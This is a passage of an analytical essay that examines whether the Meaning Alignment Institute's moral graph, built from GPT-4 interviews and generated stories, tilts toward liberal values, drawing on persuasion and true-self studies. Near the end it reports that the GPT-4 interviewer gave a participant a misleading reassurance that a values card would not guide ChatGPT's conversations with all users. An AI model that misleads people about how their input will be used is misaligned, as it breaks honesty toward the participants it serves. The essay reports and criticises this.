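Another argument for binding values relies only on the moral graph's definition of "wiser". That definition includes what Klingefjord and colleagues, following Chang, call a "more comprehensive value", one that balances an old value with other concerns. If a value is wiser when it accounts for more of what matters, a value that combines care with loyalty should rank above care alone.

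If a woman whose elderly father needs help goes by care alone, she finds him the best nurse she can afford. If she goes by both care and loyalty, she also visits him, because she has duties as his daughter that a nurse can't fulfill. Once she has learned to choose by the combined value, she no longer needs the value of care alone. If she moved from the combined value to care alone, she would leave out loyalty.

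The same reasoning applies to loyalty alone, which might lead her to visit every day without noticing that he needs a nurse. A graph that follows the definition should therefore have arrows from both sides toward combined values. An arrow from loyalty alone to care alone would need a different justification, because the method counts simply replacing one concern with another as a shift in focus.

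The definition allows such a justification when the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one. Suppose children should obey their parents only because parents usually know what will keep children safe. Then a value about children's safety captures everything important about obedience, so nothing is lost when it replaces obedience. Many conservatives would deny the premise, because they think children owe their parents respect whether or not it makes anyone safer.

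The argument for breadth favors combined values, which are not necessarily conservative. Conservatives draw on more foundations on average, but a conservative participant can submit a card that is only about obedience. A value also isn't wiser just because it mentions more concerns. A card that told a chatbot to respect all five foundations would be broad but almost useless. Klingefjord and colleagues expect a comprehensive value to show when one concern should come before another.

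Critics of the argument can also point out that the definition refers to balancing a value "adequately" with other "important" values, which doesn't require giving every concern some weight. If a superior orders a prison guard to beat an inmate, a wise guard gives the order no weight at all, rather than compromising between kindness and obedience by delivering a lighter beating. For him, a value can leave out deference to unjust authority without being incomplete.

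Some liberals extend this to the binding foundations as a whole. Haidt finds that many listeners in liberal audiences reject these concerns as immoral. They say that group loyalty leads to racism and exclusion, that authority is oppression, and that sanctity is used to control women's sexuality and justify prejudice against gay people. If they are right, moving from loyalty to care corrects an error, and a value that combines the two would bring back part of it.

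The guard's case is convincing, but it doesn't justify rejecting the whole authority foundation. In Haidt and Graham's account, despotic or exploitative leadership also violates a morality of authority. A guard who believed in that morality could refuse the order because his superior had abused his office. Care can go wrong too, as when parents protect a child so closely that he never learns to cope, but people don't conclude from this that a wise person shouldn't value care.

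The two camps may therefore disagree about fewer arrows than their theories suggest. Narvaez and colleagues describe mature thinkers as holding authorities accountable, which is compatible with respecting authorities who do their job well. Many defenders of binding values could accept a move from unquestioning obedience to that kind of respect. They would object to a new value that leaves no room for respect, and some would say the trial's upgrade from discipline to curiosity is an example.

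## Whether the same moral arguments move liberals and conservatives

The moral graph depends on how voters respond to transition stories, which work much like short moral arguments. Persuasion experiments are closer to this kind of voting than questionnaires are, because they test which arguments change liberals' and conservatives' minds rather than what each group calls important.

### Nine issues and two kinds of argument

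The lean view predicts that liberals will resist binding arguments while conservatives accept individualizing ones. Jansson and Strimling designed an experiment to test this. In 2018 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate their agreement with nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100. The positions included left-wing ones, such as support for universal healthcare and same-sex marriage, and right-wing ones, such as a ban on pornography and opposition to military cuts.

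About a week later, the participants rated the same positions again. A control group saw only the questions. A second group first read an individualizing argument for each position, and a third group first read a binding one. On pornography, the individualizing argument was that the business exploits women and puts them at risk of abuse, and the binding argument was that it is indecent and sinful. Every argument supported the stated position, so successful persuasion would always raise agreement. After two attention checks, 375 people remained: 39% were liberal, 43% conservative and the rest moderate.

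The table gives the average change across the nine issues. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference from the control group divided by the standard deviation. The last column shows how often a random reader of the arguments would move further toward the positions than a random member of the control group. It is calculated from d, assuming that the changes in both groups follow bell curves.

| Group and argument | Average change | Difference from control | Effect size (d) | Moves further than control |
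|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, none | −3.5 | | | |
| Conservatives, binding | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.44 | 62% |
| Conservatives, individualizing | 5.7 | 9.2 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Liberals, none | −3.3 | | | |
| Liberals, binding | −5.5 | −2.2 | −0.12 | 47% |
| Liberals, individualizing | 5.6 | 8.9 | 0.51 | 64% |

Jansson and Strimling conclude that arguments from care and fairness move both groups, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity move only conservatives. The averages fit this conclusion well, but the effects are small. An effect of nine points is less than a twentieth of the scale, though participants had read only a few sentences on each issue. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

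The finding about liberals and binding arguments is also less certain than it looks. The published test statistics are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about −10 to +5 points, so binding arguments may move liberals somewhat. The difference between the two kinds of argument is more certain, because liberals who read individualizing arguments ended up 11 points higher than those who read binding ones.

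Participants' moral foundations predicted their responses better than their politics did. Among those who read binding arguments, each extra point on the binding foundations (scored from 0 to 5 on the questionnaire) went with about 7 points more movement toward the positions. Once Jansson and Strimling took foundation scores into account, ideology added nothing to the prediction. A Democrat who rates authority highly might therefore respond to a story about respect much as a Republican would.

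Among people who read binding arguments, each extra point on care and fairness went with about 8 points less movement, which Jansson and Strimling had not predicted. A story that ends in obedience might put off some strongly care-minded voters rather than just fail to persuade them.

Research on machine-written arguments is also relevant because a language model writes the transition stories. In *The Moral Debater* (2022), liberals and conservatives ranked three versions of generated arguments by effectiveness. One version had a binding moral framing, one had an individualizing framing, and one had no moral framing imposed. Liberals ranked the binding version first 23% of the time and last 40% of the time, compared with 33% each by chance. Conservatives ranked one of the two morally framed versions first 75% of the time, compared with 67% by chance. These modest differences are in the same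 direction as Jansson and Strimling's.

Neither study required people to choose between a binding value and an individualizing one. Jansson and Strimling's participants read arguments for only one side of each issue. Voters judging a transition story have to place one value above another, and conservatives who respond to both kinds of argument could favor either. The two kinds moved conservatives almost equally, differing by about one point. If the same is true of stories, conservatives would split fairly evenly on those that move from authority to care, and liberals would decide the result.

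### How US opinion has moved since 1972

If care and fairness arguments persuade everyone a little, their effect should show up in opinion polls over the decades. Strimling and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 74 moral issues from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They needed a way to score how well care and fairness arguments support each position that didn't depend on their own politics.

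Souza (2020), in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country*, explains how researchers calculate a position's argument advantage, a score from −1 to 1 that compares the position with its opposite. Researchers show people a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants mark the arguments that support their own answer and those they think the other side would use. For each harm or fairness argument, the researchers take the share of people who match it with the position and subtract the share who match it with the opposite position. They then average these differences.

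Suppose 60% of people think a fairness argument supports same-sex marriage and 10% think it supports a ban. For a harm argument, the figures are 20% and 30%. The differences are 0.50 and −0.10, so same-sex marriage has an average advantage of 0.20.

Liberals and conservatives give nearly the same answers when they match arguments to positions. Across 27 issues in another national survey, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between scores based on liberals' answers and those based on conservatives'. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) also reports broad agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scores therefore don't simply reflect the raters' own politics.

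According to Jansson and Strimling, the 2019 analysis showed that individualizing support explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed over 44 years, while binding support explained little. The science magazine Nautilus reports that gay rights and gender equality gained support faster than abortion rights and affirmative action, where considerations of harm and fairness are less clear-cut. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues write in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* that liberals and conservatives moved in the same direction, with liberals in the lead.

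A score might explain past trends only because researchers fitted it to them, so forecasts are a better test. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used data up to 2010 to predict support for 63 opinions in 2018. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 4.5 percentage points using argument advantage, compared with 5.3 when they extended past trends and 6.7 when they assumed no change. For forecasts only two years ahead, argument advantage did no better than past trends.

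The test used existing data. The theory dates from 2015, so people rated the arguments after much of the change had happened and may have found the winning side's arguments easier to think of. Agreement between liberals and conservatives doesn't remove this worry, because both had lived through the same debates.

Eriksson and colleagues found a link between frequent political discussion and more liberal opinions. Among liberals, this link is stronger on issues where one side has a larger argument advantage, which is hard to explain if liberals who often discuss politics simply follow their party on everything. Moderates show a weaker link, and conservatives hardly any.

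Conservatives who talk about politics a lot don't hold more liberal opinions. This could count against the idea that discussion leads everyone to a shared wisdom, if these conservatives hear many arguments based on care and fairness. But they may mostly hear from one another, because people who often discuss politics tend to do so with people they agree with.

### The same test in 94 societies

Americans might have become more liberal for reasons specific to their country. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues therefore examined 33 issues in surveys from 94 societies in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States to match arguments to positions, this time counting harm, fairness and liberty as individualizing. The ratings from the two countries agreed almost perfectly.

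Before running the main test, the team published its plan, which covered 25 of the 33 issues in two sets. Argument advantage accounted for about 76% of the variation in change for 10 issues in 50 societies (r = 0.87) and about 29% for 15 issues in 14 societies (r = 0.54). Across all the data, it accounted for 40% (r = 0.63). Societies that put more weight on individualizing foundations relative to binding ones also changed faster toward the advantaged side.

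The next table lists issues that fit the theory well and issues that fit it poorly. A positive advantage means that harm, fairness and liberty arguments favor the opinion. The last column shows the support that an opinion starting at 50% would have after ten years at the estimated rate of change.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Support after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 65% |
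| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 41% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 44% |
| Workers should follow instructions even when they disagree | −0.32 | 50% |
| Parents may beat their children | −0.28 | 53% |
| One must always love and respect one's parents | −0.15 | 48% |

Strimling and colleagues say their prediction clearly failed for immigrant rights. They suggest that growing numbers of migrants raised economic and social worries that moral arguments don't capture.

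The last three rows are the most relevant to the moral graph because they concern obedience, discipline and respect for parents. The theory predicts that all three opinions will lose support. Support for respecting parents fell a little, support for obedience at work held steady, and acceptance of beating children rose slightly. Three issues are weak evidence, especially as the result on beating children comes from only 35 societies. But the theory's most striking successes concern sexuality and gender, and it would be risky to infer from them that deference to parents or bosses is also declining.

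The trends have other possible explanations. In the global data, binding support correlated with change at −0.65, and individualizing support had a correlation of nearly the same size in the opposite direction, because the two kinds of argument usually favor opposite sides. That makes it hard to tell whether people were moving toward care or away from tradition for some other reason. One candidate is the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's thesis that people care more about self-expression and individual rights as their societies grow richer. Strimling and colleagues reply that nobody has used it to explain why some issues move faster than others. This is a fair point in favor of their theory, but wealth could still have contributed.

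### Arguments in the other side's terms

Research on moral reframing suggests more symmetry between liberals and conservatives. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that people persuade their opponents better when they use the opponents' moral terms. Nautilus mentions experiments in which changing the moral language made liberals more supportive of military spending and conservatives more supportive of same-sex marriage.

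The two research programs agree that liberals respond best to care and fairness, but they differ over conservatives. If conservatives are moved by binding arguments, a story that ends in care will often fail to persuade them, and a liberal lean would have to come from liberals outvoting them. If Jansson and Strimling are right, the extra votes for such a story will often come from conservatives. A bridging rule would prevent a lean caused by liberals outvoting conservatives, but not one that conservatives' own votes produce.

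Jansson and Strimling object that the 2015 experiments gave mixed results across four issues and weren't designed to test whether individualizing arguments also move conservatives. Their own experiment was designed to test this, and it found that these arguments do move conservatives. It also averaged over nine issues, so the oddities of any single argument affect its result less. Their evidence on this point is better, although a replication with a larger sample would be welcome.

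Their review of earlier work also includes a result that fits neither account neatly. When researchers framed positions in brief moral language, liberals moved toward liberal positions even if the language was binding, while conservatives moved toward both liberal and conservative positions. Liberals may therefore object less to words such as "loyalty" than to the conclusions that usually come with them. For example, liberals might readily vote for a story in which a woman learns to stand by an exploited coworker out of loyalty.

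In everyday debate, such arguments are fairly rare. In a pilot study, Jansson and Strimling asked 88 people to argue for ten positions. Liberals relied more on individualizing arguments, while conservatives used both kinds equally often. Strimling also told Nautilus that advocates are "kind of stuck with the arguments that fit" their position.

Within those limits, people can choose arguments for their effect. Someone who finds pornography indecent may say in public that it exploits women, because more listeners will accept that reason. Both sides of the abortion debate can also argue from harm, one citing harm to the woman and the other harm to the fetus. So a care argument doesn't always come from someone whose main concern is care, or lead to a liberal conclusion. In the moral graph, a values card about protecting women from harm could come from a conservative's concern for purity, but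 anyone who sorted the cards by foundation would file it under care.

### Common wisdom or the mechanism of a lean

Supporters of the convergence view can read the shared response to care and fairness as evidence of common wisdom. People who disagree about almost everything else accept these reasons, as one would expect if the reasons were good, while binding arguments persuade only people who already belong to the relevant group or tradition. On this reading, a crowd that prefers care has found a standard that both sides share.

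Supporters of the lean view think the same response produces the tilt. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the movement of opinion to "liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments", which leaves conservatives constantly catching up. In Eriksson and Strimling's 2015 model, too, the outcome depends on who refuses to listen, which isn't a sign of wisdom.

Suppose one juror believes both witnesses in a trial and another believes only the first. The first witness's account will probably prevail. A record of whom each juror believed would not show whether the skeptical juror caught a lie that the other missed or was prejudiced against a truthful witness.

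The persuasion data show that binding arguments fail to move liberals, but not whether liberals should find them persuasive. Opinion trends have the same limitation. Choosing between the readings would require a standard for good moral arguments that doesn't depend on how many people accept them, and liberals and conservatives disagree about that standard too.

Some of the binding arguments in the experiment may have been weak. One presented universal healthcare as a way of "purifying America" of infectious diseases, which might seem strange to liberals and conservatives alike. But conservatives responded to the binding arguments as a set almost as strongly as to the individualizing ones, so the binding arguments can't all have been weak.

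That near-equality is some evidence against the strongest version of the common-wisdom reading. If conservatives recognized care and fairness as the better reasons, individualizing arguments should have moved them noticeably further. Instead, they seem open to both kinds of reason. Defenders of convergence can answer that wisdom shows in how people rank values after experience with both, which can't be measured by their responses to a few sentences about healthcare.

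### From policies to people in a story

The experiment and the moral graph also measure different things. Jansson and Strimling measured how far an argument shifted a participant's existing opinion. A vote on a story has no earlier rating to compare it with, so it combines what the voter already thought with whatever the story adds. A liberal who is never moved by binding arguments may still approve of a story about respect because she already valued respect. A story may also shift a conservative somewhat toward care, but not enough for him to vote "yes".

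Judging a character may not require the commitment that agreeing with a policy usually does. A secular reader can decide that a man became wiser when he began to follow his pastor's advice, given how he had lived before, without wanting a pastor of her own. This should make it easier for liberals and conservatives to approve of choices based on each other's values, narrowing the gap between the groups. But the setting may still bring policy to mind, as a story about advice to a pregnant girl will remind many voters of their views on abortion.

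Experiments on political candidates come closer to judgments of character. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two studies from the 2016 US election, with 397 and 392 participants. Conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading a message that criticized him on grounds of loyalty than after one that criticized him on grounds of fairness. Liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after reading criticism of her based on fairness than after criticism based on loyalty. Jansson and Strimling report that the two messages about Clinton did not differ in their effect on conservatives.

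So conservatives no longer looked equally open to loyalty and fairness when they judged their own side's candidate, because loyalty counted for more. If they judge the people in transition stories the same way, they would resist moves away from loyalty more firmly than the policy experiment suggests. But the result may not carry over, since voters had strong feelings about Trump and Clinton long before they read the messages, while readers of a transition story know only what it includes about the narrator.

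Marriage may be a better guide to how people judge an unknown character. In the global surveys, acceptance of adultery fell at a rate that would take support from 50% to 44% in ten years, even though individualizing arguments hardly favored either side. In Jansson and Strimling's experiment, the binding argument against affairs was that they betray one's "closest ally", and the individualizing argument was that they hurt one's spouse. A story about a husband who stops cheating could give either reason. Many liberals would probably say he had become wiser even if the story said he had learned loyalty.

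## Whether people see moral growth in changes toward their own values

Liberals and conservatives can probably agree that an unfaithful husband grew wiser when he stopped cheating, because both disapprove of adultery. They may disagree about a man who becomes more patriotic or a woman who leaves her church. If people see growth mainly in changes toward their own values, liberals and conservatives will disagree about who became wiser when the change involves a value they don't share.

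In the most closely related experiments, participants read about someone who used to live one way and now lives another, then judge whether the change reveals the person's "true self", meaning who that person is deep down. This task resembles the vote on a transition story, although participants judge the true self rather than wisdom.

### Good changes and the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies. In the first, 130 people read about characters who had changed. Some changes were for the better, such as when someone who had mistreated ethnic minorities began to treat them with respect. Others were for the worse, and some were morally neutral, such as a new preference for cats over dogs. Participants decided whether each change came from the person's true self, from the surface self (things learned from society or other people) or from neither. They attributed good changes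 to the true self more often than bad ones.

In the second study, 201 liberals and conservatives read about eight personal changes that the two groups might value differently. Four moved in a conservative direction: from gay to heterosexual, from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious, and from promiscuous to monogamous. The other four moved in a liberal direction. One person stopped denying global warming and began supporting the environment, a sexist became egalitarian, a greedy person became generous, and someone stopped vandalizing abortion clinics. Each group attributed changes more to the person's true self when they matched the group's values. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the relevant variation in ratings.

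Joshua Knobe, one of the three researchers, had discussed a real example in a 2011 New York Times essay. As Practical Ethics' *What is my "true self"?* recounts, the evangelical preacher Mark Pierpont urged gay people to seek a "cure" while fighting his own attraction to men. Telling Pierpont to be true to himself could mean that he should accept the attraction or that he should keep resisting it. Knobe argues that people choose between these readings by making "a judgment about what sorts of lives are really worth living" (quoted in The Dish's *The True Self*, 2011). The writer Noah Millman replied that the conflicted Pierpont was the real one, since both the desire and the repression came from him.

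De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues describe later research on a similar case in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*. Participants read about a man who wants to sleep with other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way.

The third study by Newman and colleagues counts against the explanation that liberals simply trust feelings while conservatives trust principles. People in the study tended to see the true self as good whether a belief or a feeling drove the behavior. A liberal who sides with the gay man's desire over his belief might therefore side with another man's belief in equality over his prejudiced feelings.

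De Freitas and colleagues found the same belief that the true self is good among Americans with a low opinion of humanity, and among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Liberals and conservatives can share this belief and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a change is moral growth, because they disagree about what is good.

### The political comparison, repeated

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. On a scale that went up to 9, participants gave good changes an average true-self rating of 6.81, compared with 5.74 for neutral changes and 5.23 for bad ones.

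The pattern held less well for some stories. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, 59% credited the true self when a boss changed for the worse, but only 44% did so when a boss changed for the better. On the rating scale, the boss's change for the better scored slightly higher.

For the political comparison, Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent instead of choosing a side. They asked about politics only after participants had rated the stories. The table shows the average true-self ratings.

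| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Among liberals and conservatives, whether the direction of the change matched a person's politics accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation, up from the original 4%. Giving independents their own category may have made the two remaining groups more distinct, as Lee and Feldman had expected. Political attitudes may also have hardened before Lee and Feldman collected their data in 2022.

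Liberals and conservatives preferred changes toward their own values about equally strongly. This challenges the argument for a liberal lean, which requires conservatives to have the weaker preference. Liberals rated liberal changes 1.22 points above conservative ones, and conservatives rated conservative changes 1.06 points above liberal ones. If these differences follow bell curves, about 80% of liberals and 76% of conservatives rated their own side's changes higher. A crowd with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, choosing between the two directions, would then favor the liberal one by only 52% to 48%.

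But voters in the moral graph trial judged one story at a time, and the separate ratings lead to a different forecast. If a rating above 5 counts as approval, about 79% of liberals and 67% of conservatives would approve of the liberal changes, while 47% of liberals and 89% of conservatives would approve of the conservative ones. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, both kinds of change would win clear majorities. A bridging rule would accept the liberal changes and narrowly reject the conservative ones, but the rejection depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 4.5, about 60% of liberals would approve of the conservative changes.

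Lee and Feldman also placed participants on a seven-point political scale. From extreme conservatives to extreme liberals, average ratings of the liberal changes rose only from 5.54 to 6.22, while those of the conservative changes fell from 7.03 to 4.34. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether people reveal their true selves by becoming patriotic, religious, monogamous or heterosexual.

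The choice of stories may explain part of this. Few conservatives defend greed or vandalism, so they had little reason to object to two of the liberal changes, but many liberals would see a gay person's change to heterosexuality as self-denial. None of the conservative changes involved obeying a parent or a boss, so the results are a better guide to loyalty and purity than to authority. Since nobody rated the same eight changes in reverse, we don't know whether the conservatives who accepted a move toward equality would also have accepted a move away from it.

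### Why a truer self need not be a wiser one

In the political study, participants rated whether "there was always something deep within" a person calling for the change. This is different from rating whether the person became wiser, because wisdom usually comes from experience. A quick-tempered woman who learns patience over twenty years may seem wiser even if nobody thinks the patience was in her all along. An accountant who quits to paint may seem truer to himself but no wiser, especially if he has children to support.

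The moral graph's definition also requires that the person no longer needs the old value. A conservative could believe that a convert to religion has found her true self and still doubt that her faith replaces what she used to value. A liberal could see her conversion as out of character but accept that it taught her something about grief that she had missed.

There is still some reason to expect a political split in wisdom judgments. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) examines four other questions on which people's moral views affect their answers: what a person values, and whether the person is happy, has shown weakness of will, or deserves praise or blame. If moral approval can affect a judgment about happiness, it could plausibly affect one about wisdom.

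*People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four studies in which the 2,911 participants did not always think that pursuing moral excellence brings people closest to their true selves.

### Agreement about famous people

Liberals and conservatives agree more when they judge a whole person. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) chose 40 people, from Mother Teresa to Adolf Hitler, whom Time magazine had named among the 20th century's most influential. In the first study, 100 professors rated how far each figure had promoted or undermined each of the five moral foundations, and liberals and conservatives gave very similar ratings. Then 177 other professors and 222 members of the public rated how moral each figure was.

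Among the professors, the estimated ratings of strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at 0.35. Among the public, the correlation was 0.76, which is high for people at opposite ends of the political scale. Mother Teresa ranked first for strong conservatives in both groups. Gandhi was in the top three for strong liberals in both groups and for strong conservatives among the public.

Frimer and colleagues then calculated how strongly promoting each foundation was associated with being rated a moral person. In the table, a positive number means that raters treated the foundation as a virtue, and a negative number that they treated it as a vice. An asterisk marks results too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

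| Foundation promoted | Strongly liberal professors | Strongly conservative professors |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Loyalty | −0.03* | 0.17* |
| Authority | −0.71 | 0.21* |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Liberals and conservatives both admired people who promoted care, fairness and purity, and the public's ratings reflected the same three virtues. The result for purity is surprising because liberals rate it low on questionnaires. But among liberals in the public sample, purity no longer predicted moral ratings once the researchers accounted for the other foundations.

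The two sides disagreed mainly about authority and, to a lesser extent, purity. Ronald Reagan was among the most divisive figures in both groups. On a scale from −3 to 3, the most conservative professors rated him almost four points higher than the most liberal ones. Frimer and colleagues consider him an outlier and conclude that the similarities between the two moralities outweigh the differences.

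They also argue that studies of political issues exaggerate moral disagreement, because issues are controversial by nature and people often aren't. This is a good reason to expect people to agree more about transition stories than about policies. But a famous person's reputation rests on a whole life, while a transition story singles out one change, as the true-self experiments do. A liberal and a conservative who both admire Gandhi might still disagree about whether a young man grew wiser by taking up Gandhi's vow of celibacy.

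The authority result fits the argument for a liberal lean, because liberal professors gave lower ratings to figures who promoted authority, while conservative professors' ratings hardly depended on it. The result may have little bearing on parents and pastors, though, because the figures who promoted authority tended to undermine fairness, and the list included Hitler, Lenin and Mao. The study also couldn't show much about loyalty, since the professors thought nearly all of the figures had promoted it.

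Frimer and colleagues asked who was moral, but people may judge wisdom by a different standard. A liberal might call Winston Churchill wise about the Nazi threat without considering him a moral example.

### What could explain the few disputed arrows

If voters in the moral graph trial saw growth mainly in their own side's direction, they should have split over moves between binding and individualizing values. Yet the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 of 71 candidate arrows because voters disputed their direction. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right:

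- People may judge wisdom more generously than they judge the true self. A voter can believe that someone learned from an experience even if it led away from the voter's own values.
- The stories supplied reasons. Some participants told Lee and Feldman that they had too little information to judge a change, such as the motive behind it. A transition story explains what the narrator was missing and how the new value helps, which could win over a skeptical reader.
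- Conservatives may have approved of liberal changes while liking conservative ones better. Lee and Feldman's ratings fit this pattern, and a yes-or-no vote on a single story would not reveal the stronger preference.
- GPT-4 may have paired few binding values with individualizing ones, leaving little for the parties to dispute.
- The software chose stories close to each participant's own value. The people most likely to object to a story may therefore seldom have read it.
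- Each arrow had few Republican voters, and those who disliked a move may have answered "not sure" instead of saying that the person had become less wise.
- The model may have written stories in only one direction, so that voters never saw the case for the opposite move.

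## What the interview and the stories do to loyalty, authority and purity before the vote

Several of these explanations involve work that GPT-4 did in the trial before anyone voted. It interviewed the participants, wrote their values cards, paired the cards and wrote the stories. If loyalty, authority or purity drops out at any of these steps, the graph can lean liberal even if the voters don't. Klingefjord and colleagues printed one complete interview and one complete story with the notes behind it, so we can examine both line by line. Two examples can't show how often the same thing happened in the rest of the trial.

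### A religious leader's word and an older person's perspective

The paper includes a table of principles that a chatbot might follow when a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. This is a condensed version:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Pro-choice" | "Follow the word of the religious leader" |
| Value, broadly defined | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Criteria for choosing | Encourage her to make her own choice, with no other agenda; find actions that affirm her autonomy | Find people in her life with more wisdom and experience who can give her perspective; help her see her life through the eyes of someone older |

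All four criteria came from participants. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether the person who gave the criteria on the right side of the table had started from the rule about religious leaders, so the table may not show how one person's wording changed.

Both criteria keep the point of the left's slogan, because the girl still decides, as pro-choice people want. The rule on the right leaves the decision to a religious leader, but under the criteria the girl makes it herself, with better advice. An older friend who had an abortion and never regretted it would satisfy both criteria, and so would the girl's pastor, though only as one adviser among several.

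The rule could easily be translated more closely, so that the chatbot helps the girl understand what her church teaches and find the strength to follow it. Someone could attend to this for its own sake, so the definition of a value doesn't exclude obedience.

The interviewer's questions may make obedience harder to express, though. Asking what "good thing" a rule enables works well for traffic laws, but people who believe they owe God obedience don't think of it as a means to something else. They can repeat the rule or name a benefit, such as guidance or peace of mind, which may then end up on the card.

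### One interview from beginning to end

In the most ideological first message, a participant invoked Jesus, called abortion murder, and wrote that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. In terms of moral foundations theory, the message combines authority, purity and care.

When the interviewer asked for a personal story, the participant first cited the commandment against killing and then, when asked again, described the pregnancy scare in college. The participant was already a Christian then but would have had an abortion, being "more concerned about myself." The participant had since matured in faith and stopped being pro-choice.

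The interviewer's remaining questions were about the participant's experience, such as which feelings stood out and whether consulting the Bible brought confidence. Neither the interviewer nor the participant mentioned the baby again. The interviewer then produced the "Religious Adherence" card. Under this card, ChatGPT should attend to situations where a user's religious beliefs guide decisions, "feelings of loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

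The table compares the first message with this card and with "Faith-anchored personal growth", the value that won in this part of the graph.

| | First message | "Religious Adherence" | Winning value, as the researchers summarize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should guide the girl | What Jesus would want | Her religious beliefs | Her personal relationship with her faith, and her conscience |
| The unborn child | Has a soul and feels pain | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
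| What she should do | Not have the abortion | Whatever fits her beliefs | Left open |

The card keeps the importance of faith and even mentions loyalty. But the girl's reason for following Christian teaching changes from God's will in the first message to her own belief in the card. The card also leaves out the unborn child, whose pain is a matter of care, so more than binding values is lost. A card about protecting the child would count as individualizing, although many liberals would vote against it.

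The participant first responded to the card with "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The interviewer replied that the card was personal and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. The participant still refused. The interviewer then asked only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT, and the participant agreed, "but only with fellow Christians." The interview ended with the card unchanged.

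The interviewer's reassurance was misleading, because the card went into the single graph that the trial was meant to produce for a chatbot everyone uses. Cards can also be chosen for scenarios other than the one they came from. When Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mix of cards, participants chose cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own scenario (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw one).

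Some of what this participant said could reasonably be left out of the card. A chatbot that serves people of every religion can hardly tell each user that all other religions are false. The belief that a fetus has a soul is a claim about the world, whereas a values card lists things to attend to. But an instruction for ChatGPT to help a frightened user consider the unborn child's life would have suited both the format and the participant's story about being too scared to think through the consequences.

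The winning value stresses personal conscience, which takes it further from the first message. In college, the participant's judgment had favored an abortion, and the participant came to see that judgment as selfish. The participant valued the Bible because it could correct a person's own judgment.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants endorsed the result. They write that most people who began with an ideological response were impressed by both their own card and the winning value. Their evidence is the ambiguous 89% figure from the fairness question. They don't report how religious participants as a group answered, or how this one did. They also found that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card after the software had merged duplicates. But a person can accept the only card offered and still prefer one the interviewer never wrote.

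The interview also contains a real transition story in the conservative direction. The participant moved from self-concern to obedience to scripture and described the change as maturing. The card records where the participant ended up but not the change. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method could replace generated stories with real ones from participants' chats. Using this participant's story would have let voters judge a move toward authority and purity.

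### What the ideology score counts

The model that scored first messages for ideology checked for slogans, attempts to persuade and strong judgments about other people's lives. The last criterion counts against some moral views more than others. People who believe that chastity or respect for parents is everyone's duty can hardly say so without judging how others live. Appeals to care can also be affected, because calling it cruel to make the girl have the baby is a strong judgment too. Messages that favor leaving people alone are the most likely to get a low score, because a model could easily miss the judgment in them. For example, someone who writes that the girl must decide for herself also has a firm view about other people's conduct, since it implies that her parents and pastor should not decide for her.

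The scores did not affect the graph, but the scoring instructions show what the researchers count as success. The instructions describe the "Religious Adherence" card as "a substantial reduction in ideology" and the winning value as a further reduction. If judging other people's lives counts as a sign of ideology, replacing a commandment with personal conscience will look like progress even if no one became wiser.

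### How GPT-4 built the story about curiosity

In the parenting scenario, the boy who won't do his homework spends all his time at his computer, and the parent wants to make him "behave properly". Two of the resulting cards are "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". The first directs ChatGPT's attention to examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement it brings. The second directs it to moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user toward their passions.

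GPT-4 wrote the transition story in stages, for the context "When motivation is an issue":

1. It named a purpose that both values share, which was to foster achievement and personal growth.
2. It wrote down what the narrator had learned, namely that curiosity can be a more powerful driver of growth "than discipline alone."
3. It reworked items from the discipline card. Curious people can be role models too, strategies for instilling discipline give way to following one's passions, and achievement feels more fulfilling when it comes from curiosity.
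4. It turned these notes into the story that participants read.

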